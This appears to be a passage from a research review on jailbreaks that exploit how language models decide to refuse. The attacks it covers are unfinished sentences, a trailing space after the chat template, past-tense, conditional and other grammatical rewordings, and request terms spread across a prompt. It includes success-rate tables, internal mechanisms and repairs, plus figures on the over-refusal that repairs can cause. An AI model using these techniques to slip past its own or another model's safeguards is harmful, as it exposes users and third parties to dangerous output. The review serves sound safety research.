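To find out when refusals appear, the team divided each answer into the text that completed the unfinished sentence, the token that ended it, and the text after that. Most of the harmful content came before the sentence ended, and most refusals came after. For example, a model trained to refuse baking questions might complete "A good sourdough loaf needs" with "strong flour, a lively starter and a long rise", and say that it can't help with baking only after it has given the ingredients.

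The team also told the models not to end the sentence, and the models then wrote more tokens before refusing. This is better evidence than the order alone, because the refusal came later when the team tried to delay the end of the sentence. But the instruction also asked for a long answer, which might delay a refusal for other reasons.

A late refusal suggests that the model can recognize the harm, but it doesn't show that the model recognized it in the request, since by then the model has also read its own harmful text. A harmful half-sentence also isn't always a full harmful answer, because one sentence may name an ingredient but can rarely fit a whole recipe.

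The pattern may differ in models that reason in writing before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that this reasoning influences whether the model refuses. To find which sentences matter, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence, let the model continue ten times from each cut, and scored the final answers. Such a model could settle on a refusal before it starts completing the user's sentence.

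### Training models to refuse mid-sentence

The KAIST team tried to train the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B to refuse at once, even if this broke the sentence. They used 1,000 unfinished harmful prompts that ended with a bare comma, a phrase introducing an example, or a phrase introducing a method. These prompts and the test requests came from different collections, so the tests also showed whether the training carried over to new requests.

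Training on unfinished prompts mostly didn't improve responses to them. Among the three trained endings, only the method opening led to clearly fewer harmful answers and earlier refusals. Among the untrained endings, results improved clearly only for the numbered procedure and got worse for most of the others. Refusals of complete questions improved more than refusals of unfinished ones, although the training contained only unfinished prompts.

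The team's explanation is that the model learned a spurious correlation, linking refusal to a particular phrase instead of to the harm in the unfinished request. The wording of the method opening is distinctive, so the model could link it to refusal. Phrases that introduce an example are common in harmless text and give no such signal.

The same kind of training made Qwen3-4B refuse earlier, but more of its answers were harmful and its writing got worse. The team suggests that this model normally reinterprets dangerous requests as safe ones, and that training it to use a stock refusal disrupted this habit. These results cover one training method with a small dataset, so they don't show that a larger, more varied dataset would fail too.

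### Neurons for stopping and continuing

The team then tried to control the models through their neurons. A neuron in a language model is a unit that produces one number for each token, and most layers contain thousands of them.

They identified termination neurons as those whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.25 with full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. To find continuation neurons, they used two instructions, one to stop as soon as anything harmful appeared and one to keep writing without end. They selected the neurons that were active at the end of a sentence only under the second instruction, which excluded neurons that respond to sentence endings in general. Fewer than 1% of the neurons remained, and the later layers had the most.

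To steer a model, the team multiplied the activity of the selected neurons:

new activity = strength × old activity

Strength multiplies the neurons' activity, so a strength of 1 changes nothing. In tests on Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, raising the strength of the termination neurons from 0.25 to 2 produced more immediate refusals and fewer harmful answers. At a strength of 4, the models refused less often and wrote unrelated text instead. Strengthening the continuation neurons increased the share of harmful answers.

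These experiments show that the selected neurons affect the outcome, but their names may be too narrow. The team also steered the continuation neurons on a standard set of harmless and harmful requests. Strengthening them made the model answer more of the harmless requests and refuse fewer of the harmful ones, so they seem to suppress refusal in general, not only mid-sentence. Weakening them to 0.25 made the model refuse more harmful requests, with little loss on harmless ones. It also barely changed scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests, which makes it the more promising of the two repairs. The team says it has not established the exact causal mechanism.

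### One space after the chat template

Lin and colleagues discovered the trailing-space effect by accident in models released in 2023 and 2024. For some of these models, the table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that got an answer without a refusal phrase, with and without a space after the chat template.

| Model | No space | Space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Llama-7B (first version) | 1% | 92% |
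| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 72% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

The effect also appeared in larger models, but its size varied greatly from model to model. The keyword measure also makes some answers look worse than they were. One of the printed successes is a fake news story in which the moon lands on the White House. In another answer, ChatGLM responded to a request for help with identity theft by beginning a numbered list of ways to protect oneself. But the team found few such mistakes when checking answers by hand, so they can't explain Vicuna-7B's rise.

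The effect depended on where the space was. Lin and colleagues also tried it at the start of Vicuna's template, before the user's message, and directly after the message, and the rate stayed at 3% in all three places. A space that a user types at the end of a message is in the third place. Only someone who controls the template can add a space after the template, such as an attacker who has tampered with a shared template or an engineer who has made a typo, which Lin and colleagues consider easy to make and hard to notice.

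Some developer interfaces did allow text at that point. With a space there, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate stayed at 0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 19% to 15%. Certain other characters raised the rates, to as much as 33% for Claude and 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Why a space might start a list

In English text, a space is rarely a token of its own. Most tokenizers attach it to the word that follows, so " bread" is a single token. Lin and colleagues split 10,000 web documents with six tokenizers and checked what followed the spaces that remained separate tokens. It was a number 96% to 100% of the time with five of the tokenizers, and 53% of the time with Falcon's.

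This suggests that a lone space leads to compliance by way of a list. The space makes a number likely, a number at the start of a reply usually begins a list, and a list is normally a helpful answer. In a large collection of chatbot conversations without refusals, about 27% of the answers contained a numbered list. Once the model has written the first number, it continues the list as it would any other compliant opening.

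The models' first tokens support part of this chain. No model started its reply with a number without the space, but with it Guanaco did so for 98% of the requests, Mistral for 97% and Vicuna for 82%. Four other models also gave harmful answers more often with the space, but they never started with a number. Two of them, the first Llama and MPT, wrote another space or line break first, so a list may still have followed. ChatGLM mostly began with letters, yet its rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 62%. An early version of the paper claimed that all the affected models tended to produce numbers, but the published version claims this only for "several".

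The list explanation also has to account for the models that resisted, such as Llama-2. Llama-2 uses the same tokenizer as Vicuna, so the tokenizer alone can't be the cause. Without the added space, Llama-2 began every reply with a space, and when the space was already there, it began with letters. Lin and colleagues infer that its later training had taught it to continue normally after a space.

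To test this, they trained two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 ordinary instructions, but put a space before each example for one copy. When the space was added to the test requests, the copy trained with spaces gave harmful answers to 23% of them, compared with 99% for the other copy. The training examples were not about refusal, so familiarity with the space was apparently enough to restore most refusals. The copy trained with spaces was still vulnerable to other punctuation marks, much as the KAIST team's training failed to carry over to new openings.

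Unfamiliar formatting may itself make harmful answers more likely. When Lin and colleagues gave models a template designed for a different model, most produced more harmful answers even without a trailing space. Understanding declined much less, at least in Mistral-7B, the one model they checked. Its score on school maths problems fell from 38.7% to 36.3% with the trailing space.

Lin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why the last token matters so much. A model predicts the next token from its activations at the last position, and the last token helps determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier one. They prove that, under certain assumptions, there exists a list of numbers that, if it represented the last token, would reduce the attention on a small set of safety-relevant tokens to almost zero. The proof doesn't show that the numbers representing a space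 have this effect.

### Do the two cases share a cause?

Unfinished sentences and trailing spaces both make some continuation more likely than a refusal, and both depend on what comes last in the input. The KAIST team got its strongest results for Llama without a template, when the unfinished sentence was at the end of the input. The space that Lin and colleagues tested worked only in the last position.

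Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, tested the role of position more directly, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B. They placed a short instruction that encourages the model to continue either inside the user's message or after it. When it was inside the message, the models usually still refused. When it came after the message, where it works much like prefilling, Llama gave harmful answers to between 16% and 58% of requests, depending on the request set. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, so these rates measure how replies began, not whether they became full harmful answers.

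The team then studied the models' attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Switching off some heads, which they called safety heads, increased harmful answers, while switching off others, which they called continuation heads, reduced them. In Llama, on the set with the 16% rate, making three safety heads five times as strong cut the rate to 4.4%, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. So in this model at least, continuing and refusing depend partly on different components that work against each other.

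The safety heads did different jobs in the two models. When Deng and colleagues switched them off in Llama, the share of harmful requests the model recognized as harmful fell from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen the share stayed at 97.1%, which suggests that its safety heads deal with refusing rather than recognizing harm. The same prompt might therefore keep one model from recognizing that a request is harmful and another from refusing it.

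Deng and colleagues also built a repair that strengthens the safety heads' influence and subtracts the continuation heads' influence. On two sets of requests, it cut Qwen's rate from 36% to 9% and from 68% to 7%, but the model's score for following instructions dropped from 72.5% to 61.6%. Training a copy of the model to imitate the repaired one gave rates of 8% and 5%, with a score of 71.9%. The team has not tested whether the same competition between heads explains other kinds of jailbreak.

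Unfinished sentences and trailing spaces most plausibly exploit the same general tendency in different ways. A model often refuses once it has finished the sentence, but a list has no such early end because each item makes another likely. Vicuna's 100% rate means that none of its answers contained a stock refusal phrase, even later on. Fixing one problem may not fix the other, since a model that has learned to continue normally after a space may still complete a harmful sentence.

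Research on newer models suggests why text just after the template might matter, although it doesn't repeat the space experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that the signs of harm in a model's activations were concentrated at the template's start-of-reply tokens. If a space follows those tokens, the model predicts its first word from the space's position instead, which might weaken the link to refusal. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested models that had become less safe after learning from another model's outputs, removing parts of the template step by step until only the request remained. The format affected how much safety the models lost, but no single part of the template fully explained the loss.

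## Grammatical form and sentence templates

A model may refuse a complete, correctly spelled request in one grammatical form and answer it in another. Unlike a typo or a stray space, grammar carries meaning. For example, a question about how people baked bread in the past may come from a historian, so a model trained to refuse baking requests would have some reason to treat it more leniently than a command. It is hard to separate such reasonable distinctions from a spurious correlation between sentence form and refusal that the model learned from its training data.

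### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, much as "Explain how to bake sourdough" might become "How did people bake sourdough?" They tried 20 rewordings of each request and counted the request as a success if at least one answer was harmful. They then repeated this with the future tense. The table gives success rates for some of the models. GPT-4 judged the answers, except in the last column, where Llama-3 70B did.

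| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense | Past tense, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% | 47% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% | 65% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% | 50% |

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer models. Repeated attempts explain only part of the effect, since GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 57% of the requests on the first past-tense attempt.

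The attack nearly always worked on most models for requests about hacking or fraud. It worked less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, where single words tend to reveal that the request is harmful. It also worked less well on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem that praises a particular event. It's easier to request information than a poem through a question about the past, so some rewordings probably changed the task.

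Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain the result as mismatched generalization, because examples of refusal rarely use the past tense. They find this surprising, since refusals learned in English do carry over to other languages, and they suggest that models represent the same idea similarly across languages but not across tenses. They didn't test that suggestion. For the weaker effect of the future tense, they propose that safety examples contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models see history as harmless. (Their appendix prints the past-tense instructions again in place of the future-tense ones, presumably by mistake, so readers can't check how the future-tense rewording worked.)

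The o1 models, which reason in writing before they answer, provide some evidence that past-tense requests work because they are read as questions about history. When the attack succeeded, summaries of the models' reasoning often showed them recognizing that the request might be harmful and then treating it as a historical question. Many of the answers were less useful than the success rate suggests, for example giving general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself. OpenAI's separate input filter also blocked fewer past-tense requests (27%) than direct ones (78%).

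To test whether missing examples were the cause, the two researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They mixed these examples with different amounts of ordinary conversation.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
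| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The harmless requests were hard to tell apart from the harmful ones because they covered the same topics. Even so, every training mix that stopped the attack also made the model refuse at least a fifth of the harmless requests. The training clearly made the model refuse more often, but the table doesn't show that the model learned to recognize harmful requests written in the past tense.

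In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for the parts of a model that respond to tense. In four open models, they compared requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense with requests that it refused in both. They identified the attention heads that mattered only in the first group. Switching these heads off lowered the past-tense success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, while switching off random heads lowered it by only about 1 to 2. So these heads contribute to the effect, but most of it remains without them.

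For a stronger repair, Park and colleagues learned multipliers that weaken the harmful influence of these heads. They trained the model to refuse with the multipliers in place, then removed them. The last two columns of the table show how often the models refused harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model | Past-tense success, original | Heads off | After repair | Harmless refused, original | After repair |
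|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 29% | 8% | 28.9% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 41% | 8% | 12.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 34% | 19% | 70.5% | 88.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% | 22% | 9% | 43.5% | 69.2% |

Models repaired with *ASGuard* still refused at least two thirds of these harmless requests, although the method minimizes excessive refusals according to the paper's abstract. Plain training with a large share of refusals led to more excessive refusals than *ASGuard* did.

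### Eight forms of one request

The past-tense rewording also turned commands into questions. Klerings and colleagues separated the two changes. They took the same 100 harmful requests, all written as commands, and had a language model rewrite each in seven other forms with the same intent. The table illustrates the eight forms with a harmless request and gives results for Gemma-2-2B when the software always picked the highest-scoring token. The last column covers 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

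| Form | Example | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command (imperative) | Explain how to bake sourdough. | 0 | 25 |
| Statement (declarative) | I need an explanation of sourdough baking. | 2 | 30 |
| Present question | How do people bake sourdough? | 11 | 16 |
| Past question | How did people bake sourdough? | 17 | 17 |
| Future question | How will people bake sourdough? | 12 | 16 |
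| Passive question | How is sourdough baked? | 10 | 8 |
| Noun phrase (nominalized) | The baking of sourdough. | 21 | 13 |
| Conditional | If someone baked sourdough, how would they do it? | 24 | 8 |

Turning the command into a present-tense question raised the number of harmful answers from 0 to 11, and putting the question in the past tense raised it to 17. Tense therefore has its own effect, but in this model the change from command to question matters more. The passive question and the noun phrase also got harmful answers that the command did not, and because neither suggests history or a hypothetical case, those answers are hard to explain as a reasonable reading of the user's intent.

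Form also affected the harmless requests. Gemma refused commands and statements most often, whether or not they were dangerous.

The main experiment tested 16 models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and tried each prompt ten times. The success rate was higher for the most successful form than for the command in every model, by between 15 percentage points for Tulu-3 70B and 71 points for Apertus 8B. Picking the most successful of seven forms after seeing the results exaggerates the gap somewhat, but the conditional was the most successful form in every model, which is unlikely to be chance. The gap didn't reliably shrink with model size, and in the Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek families it was wider for the larger model.

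The classifier WildGuard judged the answers, and an answer counted as a success only if it was both compliant and harmful. Klerings and colleagues checked 120 answers by hand and agreed with WildGuard on 110. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard had labelled a compliant answer as a refusal, so the reported rates are more likely too low than too high.

Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, found a similar difference between statements and questions in a 27-billion-parameter open model. The model refused 29.6% of prompts that stated a harmful claim and 8.3% of those that posed the same claim as a question. Asking about a claim doesn't endorse it, however, so the lower rate may be partly reasonable.

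### Strengthening a feature for commands

To find out whether grammar itself influences refusal, Klerings and colleagues looked for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B that respond to sentence form and affect the refusal direction. They measured *R*, the strength of the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and computed its gradient at each of the first five layers. The gradient is a list that gives, for each number in the activation, how much *R* would change if that number rose slightly. Every feature corresponds to a direction *d* in the same space, and its score was:

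score = *d* · gradient of *R*

If the gradient were (3, 1), a feature with direction (1, 0) would score 3 and a feature with direction (0, 1) would score 1, so strengthening the first would raise the refusal signal more. The team averaged the scores over harmful conditional prompts that the model had answered. They kept the 50 highest-scoring features in each layer that were also more active for commands than for conditionals in a separate collection of ordinary sentences. They then chose from these features by hand, using automatically written labels.

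One feature in Gemma's layer 5 was labeled as relating to imperative verbs and commands. Strengthening it made Gemma refuse all 97 harmful prompts it had previously answered across the seven other forms. Strengthening three random features to the same level produced refusals in about 18% of cases.

This shows that the feature can cause refusals, but the comparison with random features favors this feature because the team selected it for raising the refusal signal and chose the strength that raised it most. A stricter control would use features that affect refusal equally strongly but have no connection to grammar. Six of the other selected features, with labels such as "phrases that suggest actions or instructions", also produced refusals in more than 90% of cases. Similar features in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 97% and 98% of cases. The effect therefore isn't limited to one feature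 or one small model, though these features may represent instructions in general more than a grammatical form.

Weakening the feature had much less effect. Gemma stopped refusing 23% of the harmful commands but gave harmful answers to only 8%. One of the answers printed as harmful is generic advice about slot machines. In Llama-3.1-8B, weakening a similar feature led to harmful answers for 3.1% of the commands. A model that has lost the signal for a command usually still refuses, so something else must support the refusal.

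Klerings and colleagues describe refusal as a "soft AND-gate" that responds most strongly when a prompt is both harmful and phrased as a command. Gemma's responses to harmless requests on similar topics fit this description. Strengthening the command feature made Gemma refuse all of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but between 49% and 66% of the harmless ones, depending on their grammatical form. In a separate test, three models almost never refused everyday commands, so the command form alone isn't enough to trigger a refusal.

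The paper concludes that syntax is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal". Its results contradict "necessary", since Gemma refused 76 of the 100 harmful conditionals without any intervention. Sentence form is one of several influences, and it seems to decide the outcome mainly for requests already close to the boundary between refusal and compliance.

### Do the models still recognize the harm?

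Klerings and colleagues argue that the models recognize the harm in every form and fail only to act on it. Their evidence is a simple probe. They averaged a model's activations over harmful commands and over harmless ones, and scored each new prompt by comparing it with the two averages:

score = similarity to the harmful average − similarity to the harmless average

The probe classified a request as harmful if its score was positive. It learned only from commands, but its accuracy stayed at around 70% for all eight forms, compared with 50% for guessing. The success rate of harmful requests varied widely across the same forms. The team concludes that the model still recognizes harm and that some other signal must cause the failures.

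An accuracy of 70% is too low to support that conclusion. Suppose the probe correctly identifies 70 of 100 harmful conditionals, and the model answers 24 of the 100. All 24 could be among the 30 that the probe missed, and then the probe would give no sign that the model had recognized the harm in any request it answered. A stable average can't rule this out, so researchers would need the probe's results for the prompts that the model answered. Each test set also held only about 60 prompts, so a drop of several points in one form could go unnoticed.

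The probe's low accuracy doesn't show that the models fail to recognize harm either. Qwen2.5-7B refused 99% of the harmful commands, even though the probe misclassified roughly three in ten prompts. The model must have used information that such a simple probe misses.

It is also unclear what the probe detects. Wang and colleagues trained probes that were at least 98% accurate on prompts from their training collections. The team then replaced the harmful content with harmless content but kept the grammar, turning a question about making a weapon into one about making bread. The probes labelled most of these harmless prompts as harmful, and their accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o reworded some of the harmless prompts in another form, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, which indicates that these probes had relied heavily on sentence form.

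Klerings and colleagues' probe can't have made exactly this mistake, because both the harmful and the harmless prompts it learned from were commands. But it may have learned to detect particular words. Wang and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Rewording a command as a question usually keeps its nouns and verbs, so a probe that detects words would be equally accurate for every form, even if the model's recognition of harm had weakened. The harmful and harmless requests had matched topics, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

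A model does not always use the information that a probe detects. In an extreme example from *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), researchers instructed a model to withhold an answer, and a simple probe could still read the answer perfectly from the activations at the token where the model refused to give it.

The steering experiment is better evidence that the models retain some information about harm. Among prompts the model had previously answered, strengthening the same feature had a larger effect on harmful prompts than on harmless ones with similar topics. Some difference between the two groups must therefore have survived the change of form and affected the model's behaviour. This difference could still be weaker than it would be for commands, so the change of form may reduce both recognition of harm and refusal. Researchers could check this more directly with Zhao and colleagues'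 test, by asking the model whether the same request could cause harm when written in each of the eight forms.

### Commands in the training data

A spurious correlation most likely comes from the training data. Klerings and colleagues examined user prompts in three open collections and found that most ended in a command. The table shows the share at each stage of post-training. Supervised training came first in all three, followed by preference training and, in two of them, reward-based training.

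| Model family | Supervised training | Preference training | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 | 87% | 81% | 84% |
| Apertus | 59% | 81% | none |
| Tulu-3 | 73% | 82% | 60% |

The safety examples in the Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 collections were more evenly split between commands and questions, yet models trained on these collections were still sensitive to grammatical form. The team argues that the rest of the data outweighed the safety examples. That is possible, but it means a lack of questions among the safety examples can't be the whole cause. Conditionals and noun phrases might be rare throughout the data, but the team didn't count them.

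To test the cause more directly, the team trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on three versions of a tenth of Tulu-3's supervised data: one with no safety examples, one with safety examples written as commands, and one with safety examples in mixed forms. Safety examples made up only 1% of the data in the last two versions. The table shows how many requests got at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

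| Form of the request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Present question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

Refusals learned from safety examples written as commands carried over to some grammatical forms much better than to others. They lowered the rate of harmful answers by 27 to 36 points for the four kinds of question, by 12 for noun phrases and by only 5 for conditionals. Safety examples in a mix of forms then lowered the rate sharply for all of these forms, which is strong evidence that the form of the safety examples matters.

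However, answer rates already differed by grammatical form when the model had no safety examples, from 27% for statements to 90% for conditionals. That difference must come from ordinary instruction training or the base model, perhaps because questions in ordinary text usually get an answer. Safety training on commands then widened the gap between commands and conditionals from 52 points to 85.

Training on mixed forms lowered the rate for conditionals from 85% to 8% but raised the rate for commands from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues describe the first change as a drop in the worst-case rate, but commands were the worst form after training, so the worst-case rate fell to 23%, not 8%. Keeping the original number of safety examples in command form and adding examples in other forms would help show whether the rise for commands came from having fewer such examples or from a habit of obeying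 commands.

Scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following hardly changed. However, the comparison did not include refusals of harmless requests, which were the main drawback when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a model on past-tense refusals. The team presents the experiment as a test of the cause, not a general fix, because any dataset will contain some biases.

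Two defences gave mixed results. Qi and colleagues' defence trains a model to recover from a bad start to its reply. In Gemma-2-9B, it narrowed the gap between the command and the worst form only from 25 to 19 points, so sensitivity to form seems largely separate from the weakness of later words in a reply. The other defence, circuit breakers, trains a model so that harmful requests scramble its internal representations. In the two models tested, harmful commands triggered the scrambling, while the other forms mostly led to ordinary refusals. The models also refused more harmless requests. The main text of *Mood Matters* says that neither defence can fix the problem. That is hard to reconcile with the circuit-breaker results, in which the models mostly refused harmful requests.

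### Sentence templates tied to a subject

Shaib and colleagues studied a finer kind of grammatical pattern. A tagging program labels each word in a prompt with its part of speech, and a sequence of labels that appears often in the training data is a template. "Where is Paris located?" has a template that runs adverb, verb, proper noun, verb, and many other questions fit it. The team calls a template spuriously predictive of a subject when it is much more common in prompts about that subject than in the data as a whole:

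P(template | subject) ≫ P(template)

If a template appears in 30% of geography prompts but only 1% of all prompts, a model could learn to treat the template itself as a sign of geography.

To test whether models link sentence templates to subjects, the team built 21,606 training prompts from Wikipedia facts and gave each type of fact, such as a person's occupation or a city's country, its own template. They trained three OLMo-2 models on these prompts. Accuracy fell from 92–94% to 40–51% when they asked for the same facts using templates from other subjects. When they kept the original template but replaced important words with their opposites, accuracy stayed at 90–93%, even though the sentences no longer expressed the right relationship. The largest model did no better than the smaller ones.

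The models had learned to depend on the templates, but the team had tied each type of fact to one template, a much stronger link than ordinary data would contain. In the team's most striking example, the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" still got the answer "France", but the models were usually wrong when random words filled the template.

To test models that others had trained, the team used prompts from a public instruction dataset. On one test of judging the mood of short messages, accuracy with synonyms fell from 85% to 48% for OLMo-2-7B and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o when the template came from outside the subject. The way the team sorted the templates weakens this result. They didn't know which templates each model had seen with each input, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. But a model will usually do better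 on a near-copy of a prompt it got right than on a near-copy of one it got wrong, whether or not it links templates with subjects. The team also calls the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models trained on this dataset.

The case study on refusal used OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and 1,000 harmful requests. Shaib and colleagues placed instruction sentences from reasoning and maths exercises before or after each request. The training data for the reasoning exercises contained no refusals. The researchers also tried versions of each sentence with different words, all of which kept the original template except the paraphrase. The table shows how often the model refused.

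| Added sentence | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 40.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% |
| Original wording | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonyms | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Opposites | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Random words | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Paraphrase | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |

The template is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall from 40.0% to 2.5%. The version with synonyms has the same template and nearly the same meaning, but it lowered refusals by only 4.3 points, so the particular words of the original sentence must have mattered more. But opposites and random words cut refusals by about half when they came before the request, so unfamiliar text with the same template may have some effect.

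The maths sentences, by contrast, raised refusals in eight of ten cases. According to the paper's text, they reduce refusals, though less than the reasoning sentences do, and its table marks two of the increases as decreases. If templates from subjects without refusals reliably prevented refusals, both kinds of sentence should have lowered the rate.

Competing objectives may explain the strongest result better. The added reasoning sentence is an instruction to do a different, harmless task, and the model may have started that task using the harmful request as its material. A control with an equally harmless instruction that never appeared in the training data would help separate the effect of a second task from the effect of a familiar sentence.

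## Requests whose meaning must be pieced together

In the tests of grammar, one sentence still contained the whole request. A prompt can also split a request into parts that each look harmless or obscure, so that the request appears only when the model combines them. For example, a user of the model that refuses baking questions might describe a jar that bubbles overnight in one line and a very hot stone in another, then ask in the last line how long everything should take. The user never mentions bread, but a capable model can work out that they want to bake a sourdough loaf.

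A misspelled word such as "sour dou gh" is hard to read, but all its letters are in one place, so a model that repairs the word has found the forbidden subject. When a request is spread out, the model has to connect words that are far apart, or interpret an image, before it can recognize what to refuse.

### Spreading out the key terms

Sun, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, compared 100 harmful requests in their original wording with versions that spread the key terms over the prompt. The meaning remained easy to recover. For each model, the team chose a common refusal phrase and a common compliance phrase and calculated:

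preference for refusal = ln P(refusal phrase) − ln P(compliance phrase)

This measure resembles the logit gap but compares whole phrases instead of single words. If the baking model gives the refusal phrase a probability of 80% and the compliance phrase 2%, the preference is ln(0.80/0.02), or about 3.7. If spreading out the request changes the probabilities to 30% and 10%, the preference falls to about 1.1. Refusal is still three times as likely as compliance, so a lower preference doesn't always mean a harmful answer.

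The preference was consistently lower for the spread-out versions in models including Phi-4 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. However, the team's printed example of a spread-out request also includes an instruction to open the answer agreeably, which would directly raise the probability of the compliance phrase. If the original requests lacked that instruction, some of the fall came from the instruction rather than from spreading out the meaning. A fairer comparison would include the instruction in both versions or in neither.

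Sun and colleagues suggest that refusal depends partly on explicit wording, and that when a model has to reconstruct a request, it does so too late to trigger a refusal. The first claim has more support than the second.

### How much refusal depends on explicit wording

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested the effects of wording and harmful content separately. The researchers sorted public prompts into four groups of 120: harmful prompts with alarming words, harmful prompts without them, harmless prompts that sounded alarming, and ordinary harmless prompts. In their statistical model of refusal, harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 (coefficient 5.12) and alarming wording multiplied them by about 9 (coefficient 2.20). Content mattered much more, but removing the alarming words could still lower the odds of refusal considerably. The groups came from different collections,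 so other differences between the collections may have affected the estimates.

Experiments on plainly worded requests also suggest that single words matter. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), researchers used 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and intervened on a model's activations at each position in the prompt. Intervening at the dangerous word strongly affected refusal from the early and middle layers onward. A spread-out request may contain no such word, or separate it from the words that make it dangerous.

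Incidental wording can also affect whether a model refuses. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from safety training examples and kept the rest. In trained models, harmless requests that were wrongly refused produced activations closer to those for the leftover text than harmless requests that were accepted. Rewriting a request as a story or poem changes both the dangerous words and the incidental wording, and either change could weaken refusal.

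### When the meaning comes together

A model could piece together a request too late. The harm might become clear only in layers after those that start a refusal, or only after the model has begun to answer, when its own words bring the parts together.

*SafeDepth* (2026), which bears on the first possibility, trained a separate probe at each layer to detect harmful prompts from the last token. At layer 16, the probe scored the harmful prompt higher in 94.6% of random pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. Yet skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one case. So in these cases the model had a harm signal before later layers settled the response. A signal that develops more slowly might come too late for some of those layers.

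*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that the average harm signal rises steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 for harmful prompts and stays near zero for harmless ones. The paper argues that the signal should build up gradually when a prompt conceals its purpose, but these averages cover harmful prompts in general. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) comes closer to testing whether timing matters. In one case, a word took on a harmful meaning only after the layer where steering controls refusal best. This delay may have prevented a refusal, but traces of the word's innocent meaning may have done so too.

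Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) provides evidence for the second possibility. The company's researchers traced which internal features led to each word of an answer by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. In the one pieced-together request they studied, the model formed no representation of the harmful request "until it is too late". It then had difficulty stopping, as models usually do once they have begun an answer.

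The same model refused a similar prompt that spelled out a dangerous word letter by letter. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the model had put the letters together and connected the word directly to features for harmful requests. The user's intent had little effect on this connection. The model even refused a harmless safety question containing the spelled-out word, wrongly implying that the user had asked for help making something dangerous. It answered the harmless question when the prompt disguised the word in another way.

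Chen and Lindsey could not fully explain the refusals. They speculate that spelled-out words resemble jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse in training, but found no direct evidence of this. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. Still, their case shows that having to reconstruct a word doesn't always weaken refusal and can even make a model too cautious.

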